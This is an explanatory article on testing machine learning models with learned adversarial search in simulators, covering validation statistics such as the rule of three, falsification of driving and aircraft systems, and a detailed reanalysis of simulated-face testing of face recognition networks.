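# Learning to test machine learning models in simulation before critical deployment

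## What a fixed validation dataset measures and what it misses

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. To train a face recognition network, for example, developers feed it several hundred thousand labelled photographs and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. There are far too many numbers to read, so nobody can tell by inspecting them what the model will do with a new photograph, and developers test it before they put it to use. They nearly always do this by running it on labelled examples that they kept out of training and counting the errors.

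Learned testing in simulation is another kind of check. It uses two programs, a simulator that produces test cases from adjustable settings and a tester that chooses the settings. The tester runs the model on one case, records the result and uses it to pick the next case, trying to make the model fail. Researchers have tried such tests on aircraft collision avoidance software, self-driving cars and face recognition, where a single wrong output can kill someone or admit the wrong person. The failures they find can help people decide whether to deploy the model. The argument for this extra work depends on what a fixed validation dataset can and cannot measure.

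### Average error as an estimate of risk

Developers commonly split their data into three parts. They use the training data to fit the model by searching for the internal numbers that give the lowest average loss, where loss is a score for how wrong an answer is. They make choices that this search doesn't cover, such as the size of the network, by comparing versions of the model on the validation data. Lecture notes from Duke University treat this step as estimating "hyper-parameters". Developers don't use the test data until the end.

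A fixed validation dataset is a set of labelled examples chosen before the test and given unchanged to every model. Many people also speak of validating a model on its test set, and safety engineers use "validation" more broadly. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the process of ensuring that a system fulfils its purpose in the environment where it will operate.

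The quantity such a dataset estimates is the average risk. For a model f, an input x with correct label y, and a loss L, it is

R(f) = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

where the average E runs over all the pairs (x, y) that the source of the data could supply, each weighted by how often it turns up. With the simplest loss, 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, R(f) is the error rate. Nobody can compute it directly, as Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, point out, because nobody knows the full distribution. Developers therefore take n examples from it and average over those:

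R̂(f) = (1/n) × the sum of L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the n examples

For this to work, the test examples must come from the same distribution as the training examples without overlapping them, since a model can do well on a photograph it has memorised. If a model gets 1% of 10,000 independent examples wrong, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, and the true error rate very probably lies between 0.8% and 1.2%. The number of possible photographs does not enter the formula, so 10,000 examples measure a given error rate equally precisely for faces, street scenes and chest X-rays, which explains much of the method's popularity.

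A fixed validation dataset measures a model's average performance over the distribution the data came from. The operating distribution, meaning how often each condition occurs where the model will be used, may differ. For example, a model that passed validation on daylight pictures from a news archive may be deployed at an unlit gate. Mohseni and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's error on its test set from its "operational error" in the open world.

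### What a clean result still allows

Suppose the model makes no mistake at all on the n test cases. Its failure probability p, the share of cases drawn from the operating distribution that end in failure, need not be zero. Even if the test cases do come from that distribution, a model with failure probability p gets through n independent cases cleanly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The question is how large p can be before a clean run becomes implausible. With 5% as the cut-off:

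(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If n independent cases produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. After 10,000 cases without a failure, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system making a million decisions a day would fail 300 times a day. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presents the rule to surgeons reporting operations without complications, and gives it for series of more than 30 patients.

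The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate and a poor best guess of it. If one model passes 1,000 cases without a failure and another passes 10,000, their bounds differ tenfold, though the results give no evidence that either fails more often. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related criticism that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism.

Rare and grave failures can take an impractical amount of test data to measure. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they match the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Even with no fatalities, showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles, or about twelve and a half years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of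 that size to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that, in general, being confident that a failure rate is below ε requires at least 1/ε trials. This is a bare minimum, because a model with a failure rate of exactly ε still has about a 37% chance of getting through 1/ε trials without failing. The constraint applies both to fixed datasets and to random testing, in which a program draws simulated cases from a fixed distribution and does not use the results to choose later cases. A simulator makes each case cheaper to run but does not reduce the number needed.

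### Rare conditions, hidden causes, passive cases

A small average error can hide a complete failure on rare cases. In *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2019) imagine a driving dataset with a million ordinary images, in which the car should keep going, and one image with a baby in front of the car. A model that never brakes scores 99.9999%. Giving the baby image a much larger loss would make the score reflect the failure, but developers would still learn almost nothing from that one image about how the model handles babies in other clothes, postures and light.

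A condition that occurs once in 1,000 cases will appear about ten times in a dataset of 10,000. Even if the model handles all ten correctly, its failure rate under that condition could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. (This is the exact bound, because ten cases are too few for the rule of three's 3/n approximation.) A larger dataset helps, but slowly, because conditions combine. Shu and colleagues describe an image by twelve factors, including the position of the camera and the strength and direction of the light. With only ten values for each factor, a single object has a trillion possible images.

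When a model makes a mistake on a fixed dataset, the dataset seldom shows why. A face recognition model might fail on a dark photograph of a turned head, taken with a cheap camera, and any of these factors could be the cause. Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues call test data "unruly" in *Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* because the factors behind each image are hard to control or even understand, and most datasets come from people who did not control the lighting. Annotators can label the images as dark or bright afterwards, but if the dark images are mostly the ones with turned heads, the labels will not separate the two causes. Separating them requires changing the light while keeping everything else the same. Photographing thousands of people under controlled lighting would be slow and very expensive, and would show only the effect of lighting.

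Recorded cases also do not react to the model, which hardly matters for a program that sorts photographs but matters a great deal for one that drives. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, describe the loop in a self-driving car. A perception system estimates where the obstacles are, a planner chooses a path, a controller steers and brakes, and the car's movement changes what the sensors pick up next. In a recorded video, the next frame is the same however hard the model brakes. The recording can reveal that the network missed a pedestrian in frame 40, but it cannot show whether the network would have recovered by frame 45 and the car stopped in time, because those events never took place. Their timing often decides whether there is a collision, and a dataset of separate images does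 not capture it.

### Adding a simulator and a tester

A simulator largely avoids the problem of hidden causes because it produces each case from set parameters, such as head angle, lighting or a pedestrian's speed. Whoever runs it knows the exact parameters behind every failure and can change them one at a time. If it simulates a whole environment, the environment also reacts to what the model does. Labels often require no manual annotation. For instance, Ruiz and colleagues render a front view and a side view of a face from the same shape and skin texture settings, so they already know that the correct answer is "same person".

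Rare conditions remain a problem if the simulator draws its settings at random, so a tester can choose them instead. Shu and colleagues compare a fixed dataset to a standardised test, and their own tester, the "adversarial examiner", to an interviewer who starts with general topics and then asks more about those where the candidate seems weak. For each object, the tester proposes a setting, the simulator renders it, the model answers, and the tester updates its estimate of where the loss is high. The model itself stays unchanged. One of their two testers uses reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward, here the model's loss. Other testers look for the most likely failure or estimate the probability of failure, so what a result means depends on the tester's aim.

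The experiment used ShapeNet, a library of about 51,000 three-dimensional objects in 55 classes, and two image recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet34. From each class the researchers took the object that the network recognised most confidently, which favoured the network. The tester controlled nine of the twelve factors. AlexNet gave the correct class an average probability of 64% at the start and 2% after the tester had trained for 500 steps of reinforcement learning. For almost every object, the tester could find some combination of light and viewpoint that made AlexNet fail, which does not mean that AlexNet is nearly always wrong. Ruiz and colleagues report a similar contrast for a face recognition network, with 99.1% accuracy on a standard set of real photographs and 36% under a learned test.

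| | Fixed validation dataset | Learned testing in a simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the cases | People, before the test | The tester, one after another, within ranges that people set |
| Whether the cases depend on the model | No; every model gets the same ones | Yes; different models usually get different ones |
| Where the labels come from | Human annotators or existing records | The simulator parameters, or a rule such as "no collision" |
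| What the resulting number means | Estimated average error on the distribution the data came from | How badly this model did on the cases this tester found with this budget |
| Comparing two models | Direct, case by case | Needs the same simulator, tester and budget, and some caution even then |
| How the test goes stale | Conditions change, top scores bunch together, developers tune their models to the set | The simulator falls behind the world, or developers repair only what this tester tends to find |

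A score from a learned test depends on the tester as well as the model, so it is incomplete unless the tester is named. Shu and colleagues tested AlexNet and ResNet34 with both a reinforcement learning tester and one based on Bayesian optimisation, a search method that fits a statistical model to the losses seen so far. After 500 steps, the Bayesian tester had brought AlexNet down to 25% and ResNet34 to 46%, while the reinforcement learning tester had brought them down to 2% and 13%. AlexNet was the weaker network in both tests, but by about 20 points in the first and 11 in the second.

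### What fixed datasets do well

One advantage of a fixed dataset is that its photographs are real, so developers need not wonder whether a model failed because of its own weakness or because of an oddity in the rendering software. Ruiz and colleagues concede that simulated and real images generally follow different distributions. Developers who use a learned test therefore have to deal with a problem that a well-collected dataset largely avoids, which is establishing the simulator's fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the aspects of the world that affect the model's behaviour.

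A fixed dataset also lets laboratories compare models without working together, for example by measuring error rates on the same 10,000 images. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes shared benchmarks as the dominant way to evaluate models and to coordinate research around common problems. A large, representative dataset is better than simulation for determining which of two models makes fewer mistakes on average.

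Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists the usual criticisms of benchmarks, which are that they invite gaming, that researchers gradually fit their models to the test set, and that results carry over badly to the real world. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the test set in over a hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform. Entrants could repeatedly check their progress against one held-out set, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking, and the study compared the rankings on the two sets. There is more support for the criticism about real-world performance. Mohseni and colleagues cite work showing that the fixed test set of ImageNet, for years the standard benchmark in image recognition, covers too little of the visual world to measure reliably how well the best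 classifiers generalise.

### From control systems to vision models

Much of learned testing comes from control engineering, where engineers can write a safety requirement as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens when. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Falsification is the search for a simulated run that violates the formula. Random search may take far too long if such runs are rare, so it helps to measure how close each run came to a violation. Temporal logic has such a measure, called robustness, which Corso and colleagues trace to publications of 2009 and 2010. Robustness is positive for a safe run, shrinks as the run nears a violation and turns negative once the violation occurs, so a search procedure can look for violations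 by minimizing it. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) lists search procedures that researchers later tried, including genetic algorithms, tree search and deep reinforcement learning.

Falsification alone can find a failure too improbable for any engineer to act on. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee of NASA's Ames Research Center and colleagues applied to aircraft collision avoidance software, takes probability into account. Its tester makes a small change to the environment, called a disturbance, at each time step and earns more reward for a failure that needs only likely disturbances.

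In 2018, researchers extended both lines of work to systems with learned components. Tuncali and colleagues applied falsification to simulated cars that use neural networks for perception. They searched over arrangements of the scene, whereas earlier attacks on such networks had altered pixels. Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a network to predict where a simulated driver or humanoid would fail, and used it to choose the test cases. The next year, Shu and colleagues applied the idea to still images. Ruiz and colleagues later applied it to face recognition models trained on real photographs, which raised the question of whether weaknesses found on synthetic faces also appear on real ones.

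More recent work has moved from finding failures to estimating their probability. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) argues that falsification tends to settle on a single failure, either the most likely or the most severe, and leaves the rest of the failure space unexplored. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook due in November, brings techniques from several disciplines into one framework for students.

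## Testing as a game between a tester and a model

Learned testing works like a game between two players, the tester and the model under test. On each move, the tester chooses simulator parameters and then receives a payoff, which is higher the worse the model performs. The game ends when the tester has used up its budget, usually a fixed number of simulator runs.

In a test with still images, one move determines the whole test case. If the simulation runs over time, the tester may also choose a disturbance at every time step, such as a gust of wind or a change in a pedestrian's direction, and the test case is the entire sequence. The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible disturbances at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences.

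The tester must at least observe whether each run ended in failure, but it does better with a measure of how close the run came to failure, such as robustness. For collisions, Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* lists miss distance, the closest that two vehicles or aircraft came to each other, as a common choice. If a simulated car missed a pedestrian by three metres in one run and by 40 centimetres in another, the tester can try small variations of the second run. Some testers also read the simulator's state after every step, such as the position and speed of each road user.

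Testers can often run only a small number of tests because simulators are slow. *ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a testing framework for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Each test case covered 30 to 60 seconds of driving, and a batch of 100 took between 2 hours 20 minutes and 6 hours 24 minutes, depending on the track and the tester.

### One-sided search and two-sided game

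The model does not learn during the test. It may react to a pedestrian in complicated ways, but it will react in the same way, or with the same odds, the next time the situation comes up. The tester is therefore searching a fixed landscape for its high points. Write L(θ, s) for the loss that a model with internal numbers θ suffers on case s, and S for the set of cases the tester may choose from. The tester's problem is

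max over s in S of L(θ, s)

in which only s varies. Corso and colleagues make the same assumption: the system and its environment stay fixed, so disturbances are the only way to influence what happens.

A real contest begins when developers retrain the model on the failures and test it again. They want the θ whose worst case is as mild as possible:

min over θ of max over s in S of L(θ, s)

Changing θ may remove an old failure or create a new one somewhere the tester has already searched, so a list of failures describes only the version of the model that was tested.

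### Three objectives and an example

Let P(s) be the probability of case s under the operating distribution, and F the set of cases that end in failure. A tester can have any of three objectives:

1. Any failure, or the worst one: find an s in F, or the s in S with the highest L(θ, s).
2. The most likely failure: find the s in F with the highest P(s).
3. The failure probability: compute p = the sum of P(s) over every s in F.

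The tester's payoff has to match the objective. To find the most likely failure, Corso and colleagues describe a payoff in two parts. A safe run scores higher the closer it came to failure, and a failed run scores higher the more probable it was. They add that a single formula, which gives some weight to probability in every run, may be easier to optimise.

An invented example shows how far the objectives can diverge. A self-driving car meets three conditions, and a failure is a collision.

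| Condition | Share of drives | Failure rate in that condition | Contribution to the average | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.900 | 0.0001 | 0.000090 | 23% |
| Rain | 0.099 | 0.002 | 0.000198 | 51% |
| Dense fog | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.000100 | 26% |
| All drives | 1.000 | | 0.000388 | 100% |

The average failure rate is 0.000388, or about one drive in 2,600. Fog has by far the highest failure rate, but more failures happen in rain than in any other condition. Eliminating every failure in fog would lower the average to 0.000288, while eliminating every failure in rain would lower it to 0.000190.

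The most likely single failure may not occur in the condition with the highest failure rate or in the one that causes the most failures. Suppose clear weather and rain each consist of a million cases, equally likely within that condition. In clear weather, 100 cases fail, each with a probability of 9 in 10 million. In rain, 2,000 fail, but each is about a ninth as probable. The most likely failure is then a clear-weather case, although rain causes more than twice as many failures overall. Anyone who reads "most likely failure" as "most common kind of failure" will start by fixing clear-weather failures when fixing those in rain would prevent more.

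Random testing would reveal little about fog. On average, only one in 1,000 random drives would be in fog, and a test of 1,000 drives would have a 37% chance of including none and a 68% chance of ending without a collision. A tester that tried just 20 drives in each condition would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one failure in fog. However, its raw failure rate would greatly overestimate the risk, because it would test in fog far more often than the car will ever drive in it. Two failures in 60 drives would be a rate of 3.3%, about 86 times the true average.

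The three objectives can share one set of simulator runs. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for aiming at the third, estimating the failure probability, because a tester that maps out where failures lie to do this will also find individual failures and can then pick out the most likely. But finding one failure, even the most likely, does not give the failure probability.

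### The adversarial examiner

Shu and colleagues score a model in a way that combines an average with a worst case:

score = the average over objects of [ max over s in S of L(object, s) ]

The average is over the objects in the test, and the maximum is over the light and camera settings for each object. The settings aren't weighted by how often they occur in operation, so a rare viewpoint counts as much as a common one.

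No formula gives the maximum, so the tester searches for it step by step, choosing each setting based on all the earlier ones and their losses. The two testers store this history differently. The reinforcement learning tester is a small neural network that chooses values for nine factors one at a time, each from 100 options and based on the values already chosen. It keeps no list of past cases, but a high loss makes it more likely to make similar choices in future. The Bayesian tester stores every case and its loss. It uses a statistical model to estimate the loss at untried settings and the uncertainty of each estimate, then tries the setting where the loss could plausibly be highest.

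The Bayesian tester was faster at first. After 100 steps it had reduced AlexNet's average probability for the correct class from 60% to 44%, while the reinforcement learning tester had made no progress (64% at the start, 66% after 100 steps). By step 300 the reinforcement learning tester was ahead, having reduced the probability to 19%, compared with 30% for the Bayesian tester.

The comparison is less even than it looks. The reinforcement learning tester used batches of 32, so if every step rendered a full batch, 500 steps would have taken 16,000 images, compared with about 500 for the Bayesian tester. The reported loss is also from the last case tried, not the highest found, so a Bayesian tester that was still exploring at step 500 could have ended on an easy case after finding a much harder one.

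Shu and colleagues also checked whether the tester finds known weaknesses. They trained a ResNet34 network only on images from within 30 degrees of the horizontal, so it never saw an object from directly above or below, and then let the tester use every angle. The misclassified images of cans formed two large groups, one seen from the top and one from the bottom. This is good evidence that the method works, though the gap in the training data was not hard to find because it covered two thirds of the range of angles.

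In another experiment, they varied the number of training images per object. After 200 steps of the reinforcement learning tester, a network trained on ten images per object still gave the correct class 64% on average, and a network trained on one image gave it 19%. With the Bayesian tester, the figures were 50% and 11%. Both testers ranked the networks as expected, but the network trained on one image would probably do worse on an ordinary test set too. Changing the order in which the reinforcement learning tester picked the factors made little difference, at least for the lamp they examined.

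### What each search method needs from the simulator

Testers differ in how much access to the simulator they need, and this often determines which ones an engineer can use. A company may not let outsiders read its simulator's internal state, and some simulators cannot repeat a run exactly. Corso and colleagues compare methods largely by these requirements.

| Method | How it picks the next case | What the simulator must provide | Main drawback |
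|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws from a set distribution | The outcome of each case | Spends most runs on safe cases when failures are rare |
| Evolutionary | Combines and alters the highest-scoring cases so far | A numerical score for each finished case | No guarantee of reaching the worst case |
| Bayesian | Predicts scores from past cases and tries the most promising | A numerical score, which may be noisy | Copes badly with many parameters or a long history |
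| Policy gradient | Shifts a network's choices towards those that scored well | Scores for many runs; in tests over time, usually also single steps and a readable state | Needs many runs, and training can be unstable |
| Tree search | Extends the most promising sequences of disturbances | A restart, control at each step, and exact repetition of a sequence | Needs adapting when a disturbance can take any value in a range |

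*Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (Moghadam, Borg and colleagues, 2022) used evolutionary search to test the lane-keeping system of a simulated car. Each test case was a road. The tester started with a set of roads and measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane on each. It then produced new roads by swapping sections between existing ones and making small random changes, kept the roads on which the car strayed furthest, and repeated this until time ran out.

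Tree search can work with little access to the simulator. According to Stanford AI Lab, Ritchie Lee and colleagues tested aircraft collision avoidance software without seeing the simulator's state. They controlled the simulator only through random seeds, the numbers that determine what a random number generator will produce. A system's owner could allow such a test without revealing how the system works.

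The evidence that learned testing finds more failures than random testing is favourable but uneven. Ramakrishna and colleagues tested Learning by Cheating, a camera-based driving program that scored 100% on the original CARLA benchmark. Their tester drew cases at random until one scored badly, then tried similar cases. In 100 cases per town, it found 27 failures in one town and 21 in another, compared with 17 and 13 for random testing. It found about 60% more failures per case, but only about 30% more per hour because it ran more slowly. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference in either town taken alone.

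The replication study *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) could not confirm an earlier finding that a reinforcement learning tester outperformed random testing. A redesigned tester, better suited to the states and actions of the driving task, did outperform random testing. Since a tester that learns isn't necessarily better than random testing, an engineer needs to compare the two on the same budget.

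Some recent testers combine methods. *Dynasto* (2026) trains a reinforcement learning tester to interfere during the drive, then runs an evolutionary search over the starting conditions. On one driving system, this found 11.4% more failures than optimising the interference and starting conditions together, and in another comparison the advantage was about 78%. Optimising them together sometimes found more failures, but its results were less stable.

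A search that finds no failure is hard to interpret. The rule of three does not apply, because the tester did not draw its cases independently from the operating distribution. Corso and colleagues describe measures of coverage, such as the size of the largest region in which the tester tested no cases, but these become hard to compute as the number of parameters grows. The reinforcement learning tester of Shu and colleagues had 100 values for each of nine factors, or 10¹⁸ possible settings for every object. Stanford AI Lab says more research is needed on how safe a system is when a search finds no failure.

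### A current tool

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for testing policies, which are programs trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions. Many simulators for them share two commands. "Reset" starts a new run, and "step" carries out one action and returns the result. Gimitest runs the user's own code before and after each command. That code can set the starting conditions, change what the policy observes, check for failure and record what happened. The user also supplies the search method, so the same set-up can be used with several testers.

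In one demonstration, Gross and colleagues compared three testers on a policy for landing a spacecraft in Lunar Lander, a standard practice environment. The testers were random testing, an evolutionary search and a fuzz search, which keeps a pool of revealing cases and prioritizes those where small changes matter most. They chose only the horizontal and vertical force on the craft at the start, each between −1,000 and 1,000. The policy failed if the craft crashed or left the screen, but it landed safely from most starting conditions. The evolutionary and fuzz searches found failures in distinct clusters, while random testing showed that the policy was especially unsafe when the force pushed the craft down and to the right. These differences come from the testers, since all three tested the same policy. A cluster of failures may partly reflect where a tester kept looking, and only random testing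 gave an undistorted picture of how failures were spread over the allowed forces.

The intended workflow is to deploy a policy if the test finds no faults and to retrain it otherwise. That rule would be too simple for a critical system, because a search that finds no faults proves little. Gimitest cannot yet run tests in parallel, and its developers have not studied it with separate simulators such as CARLA, so the published demonstrations cover small environments.

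### Allowed cases and the definition of failure

Before the game starts, people decide which cases the tester may choose and what counts as a failure. Either decision can change the result even if the model stays the same. If the engineers in the driving example leave fog out of the allowed set, rain becomes the worst condition and the measured failure probability drops from 0.000388 to 0.000288.

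If the set is too wide, the tester can cause failures that no model could avoid. For example, a tester allowed to place a pedestrian one metre in front of a car travelling at 50 km/h will soon do so, and the result will be useless for judging the model because no car could stop in time. Engineers therefore add constraints. Ramakrishna and colleagues give the tester ranges for cloud, rain, time of day and traffic, and limit how quickly these can change from one case to the next. Corso and colleagues cite a driving test that penalises the tester when the simulated road users break traffic laws.

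For image recognition, Shu and colleagues allow only images that a person would still give the original label. In their experiment, bowls and barrels were among the easiest classes to make the network fail on, because both look like plain round shapes from below. A person who saw only that view might confuse them too. If so, those images should not have been allowed, and the network is not at fault for failing on them.

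The definition of failure involves similar choices. Moghadam and colleagues count a failure when more than a set percentage of the car is outside its lane, so a lower percentage produces more failures from the same drives. Gross and colleagues use a definition that needs no such threshold. They tested a policy that balances a pole on a moving cart, and counted a failure when it succeeded from a difficult starting position but not from an easier one, with the pole closer to upright. They found over 100 such cases.

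A broad definition of failure can even change which model looks better. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran Learning by Cheating and a second driving program, Transfuser, on the same 100 random cases, and counted a collision, a traffic violation or an unfinished route as a failure. Transfuser failed 23 times and Learning by Cheating 13 times. But most of Transfuser's extra failures were timeouts, which include runs where the car braked hard and never moved again. Transfuser had fewer collisions and traffic violations than Learning by Cheating, so a buyer who cared mainly about collisions would choose Transfuser despite its higher total.

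## A learned test of face recognition models

Ruiz and colleagues posted their paper on face recognition in June 2021 and presented it a year later at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They tested networks for face verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. In the first stage, a tester learns to produce a simulated face that the network gets wrong. A second algorithm then checks whether the network also fails on similar faces.

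A verification network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. The system then compares the two embeddings, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. If it reaches a threshold T, the system classifies the photographs as showing the same person. For the network that Ruiz and colleagues examined most closely, T was 0.298.

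Each test case paired a front view of a simulated person with another view of the same person, so a similarity below T was a failure. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this error a false negative and calls its rate in one-to-one comparisons the false non-match rate. The test could not find the opposite error, in which the network accepts a stranger, which is usually more dangerous at a border.

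### The simulated faces

The simulator took the geometry of the human head from FLAME, an existing model based on 3,800 three-dimensional scans, and the skin from the existing Basel texture model. Each shape parameter set how many standard deviations the head was from the average in one respect. Other parameters controlled the jaw, the expression, the lighting and the direction the head faced. Rendering software turned these settings into a picture.

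In the smaller experiment the tester controlled 30 parameters, 15 for shape and 15 for texture. In the larger one it controlled 62, including how far the head turned sideways (yaw) and tilted up or down (pitch). Each shape and texture parameter had to stay within two standard deviations of the average.

These limits do not guarantee a plausible face. If the 60 shape and texture parameters are independent and normally distributed, their squares add up to about 60 for a typical person, with a standard deviation of 11. A face at the limit on every parameter would have a total of 240, far above that of any real person. The tester's reward did not depend on how common a face was, so it was trained to find any failure, however unlikely.

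### How the tester learns

The tester is a Gaussian distribution over the simulator parameters, with a mean for each parameter and a fixed variance of 0.05. Reinforcement learning researchers would call this distribution a policy. One search consists of up to 200 iterations of the following steps:

1. Draw K sets of parameters from the distribution.
2. Render a pair of pictures from each set and run the network on them.
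3. Stop if any pair fails.
4. Otherwise, move the means towards the sets that came closest to failure.

The fourth step uses REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient algorithm. Write ρ for a set of simulator parameters, π(ρ) for its probability density under the policy, and R(ρ) for the reward. The tester tries to maximize the average reward J. It cannot work out the slope of R directly, because simulators generally don't supply derivatives. REINFORCE only needs the slope of the policy, which is easy to calculate:

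∇J = ∫ R(ρ) ∇π(ρ) dρ = ∫ R(ρ) π(ρ) ∇log π(ρ) dρ = E[ R(ρ) ∇log π(ρ) ]

For a Gaussian with means μ and fixed variance σ², the slope of log π with respect to μ is (ρ − μ)/σ². The update is therefore

μ ← μ + α × (1/K) × the sum of (R(ρₖ) − β) × (ρₖ − μ)/σ² over the K sets

where α sets the step size and β is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. Subtracting the baseline makes the updates less noisy. For example, suppose one parameter lengthens the nose and its mean is 0. A face with a value of +0.2 gives a similarity of 0.55, when 0.60 is typical. That is closer to failure than usual, so the tester moves the mean towards longer noses. A face with a value of −0.2 and a similarity of 0.65 would push the mean in the same direction.

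The reward in the method published by Ruiz and colleagues seems to have the wrong sign. They define the reward as the negative of the loss and have the tester maximize it, but they also define a failure as a loss above a threshold. Taken literally, these definitions would lead the tester to the faces that the network recognizes best. The reward has to rise with the loss. For example, the two could both equal the negative of the cosine similarity, so that a similarity of 0.55 gives a reward of −0.55, which is higher than the −0.60 for a typical face. The mistake is probably only in the write-up, since the searches did lower the similarity.

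### Finding a planted weakness

Before searching for unknown weaknesses, Ruiz and colleagues checked whether simulated faces could reveal a known one. They trained a normal network on about 491,000 photographs from CASIA WebFace, a collection of labelled faces. They trained two others on the same collection without the faces turned far to one side. Their yaw scale runs from −1, a full profile in one direction, to +1, a full profile in the other. They removed faces below −0.5 for one of these networks, which left about 440,000 photographs, and faces above +0.5 for the other, which left about 449,000.

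They then rendered 25 simulated people from the front and at angles across the whole range, and plotted each network's similarity against yaw. The area between two curves measures how much worse the weakened network did than the normal one. Only the relative sizes of these areas matter here, and the middle interval is twice as wide as the others.

| Yaw of the simulated face | Area between normal network and network trained without negative yaw | Area between normal network and network trained without positive yaw |
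|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 8.69 | 2.71 |
| −0.5 to +0.5 | 2.83 | 2.76 |
| +0.5 to +1 | 4.68 | 8.46 |

Each weakened network did worst on the side missing from its training data, and the contrast was clearer on the negative side. At a full negative profile, the network that had never seen such faces fell 0.18 below the normal one, while the other weakened network fell only 0.01 below it. At a full positive profile, the corresponding gaps were 0.16 and 0.10, so the network that had seen such faces also did noticeably worse than the normal one. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the normal network's general advantage to its larger training set, but the size of the training set does not explain why the gaps were so uneven.

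This is good evidence that simulated faces can reveal a large weakness in a network trained on photographs. It is not evidence for the learned search, because the researchers tested every angle and already knew what to look for. They also did not report how the weakened networks performed on real side-view photographs. NIST used 200,000 such photographs in a 2019 evaluation, though it does not give developers access to them.

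### What the drop to 36% measures

The network that fell from 99.1% to 36% scored the higher figure on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs. It also recognized 99 of 100 simulated people whom Ruiz and colleagues drew at random. The 36% figure comes from 100 searches.

The reported accuracy is the share of searches that ended without finding a failure. The other 64 searches each found a face that the network got wrong. Each search could try up to 200 sets of faces and needed only one failure, so this result does not mean that the network fails on 64% of faces, or even on 64% of unusual faces. With a limit of 400, the same network would probably have had a lower reported accuracy.

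The 99% for random testing comes from one attempt per person, so the two percentages are not comparable. If 1% of random faces fail, a run of 200 random faces has an 87% chance of including at least one failure:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

By that calculation, random testing with 200 attempts would have done better than the learned search, which succeeded 64% of the time. The estimate is very rough because it rests on one failure in 100 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 0.03% to 5.4%, so the chance of success over 200 attempts could be anywhere from 5% to almost 100%.

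### Whether the search beat random testing

The experiment with 62 parameters provides more evidence. It covered four networks, all with at least 98.85% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Between them, the networks used two training methods, ArcFace and CosFace, and three network designs. Ruiz and colleagues compared the learned tester with three alternatives. Uniform random testing made every value within the limits equally likely, and Gaussian random testing drew values from a wide bell curve. The researchers tried 1,000 cases with each of these two methods. The third, random optimization, typically takes random steps and keeps those that improve the score.

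The table converts the published accuracies into failure counts. Its last column, which is calculated rather than published, gives the chance of finding at least one failure in 200 cases at the failure rate seen in Gaussian random testing.

| Network | Failures in 1,000 uniform random cases | Failures in 1,000 Gaussian random cases | Successful searches out of 100, random optimization | Successful searches out of 100, learned tester | Chance of a failure in 200 Gaussian random cases |
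|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 51 | 75% |
| CosFace, CBAM-ResNet50 | 1 | 4 | 14 | 43 | 55% |
| ArcFace, SE-CBAM-ResNet50 | 2 | 23 | 27 | 66 | 99% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 0 | 2 | 4 | 42 | 33% |

The published accuracies were 34% to 58% under learned testing and 99.8% to 100% under uniform random testing. Again, accuracy is measured over whole searches for learned testing and over single cases for random testing.

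Ruiz and colleagues also claim that learned testing was 400% more sample efficient for the first network. Learned testing found 51 failures in 12,587 iterations across 100 searches, a rate of 0.41% per iteration. Uniform random testing found one failure in 1,000 cases, or 0.10%. The rate for learned testing is about four times as high, an increase of about 300% rather than 400%. Because random testing found only one failure, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0.003% to 0.56%, so it may have been just as efficient.

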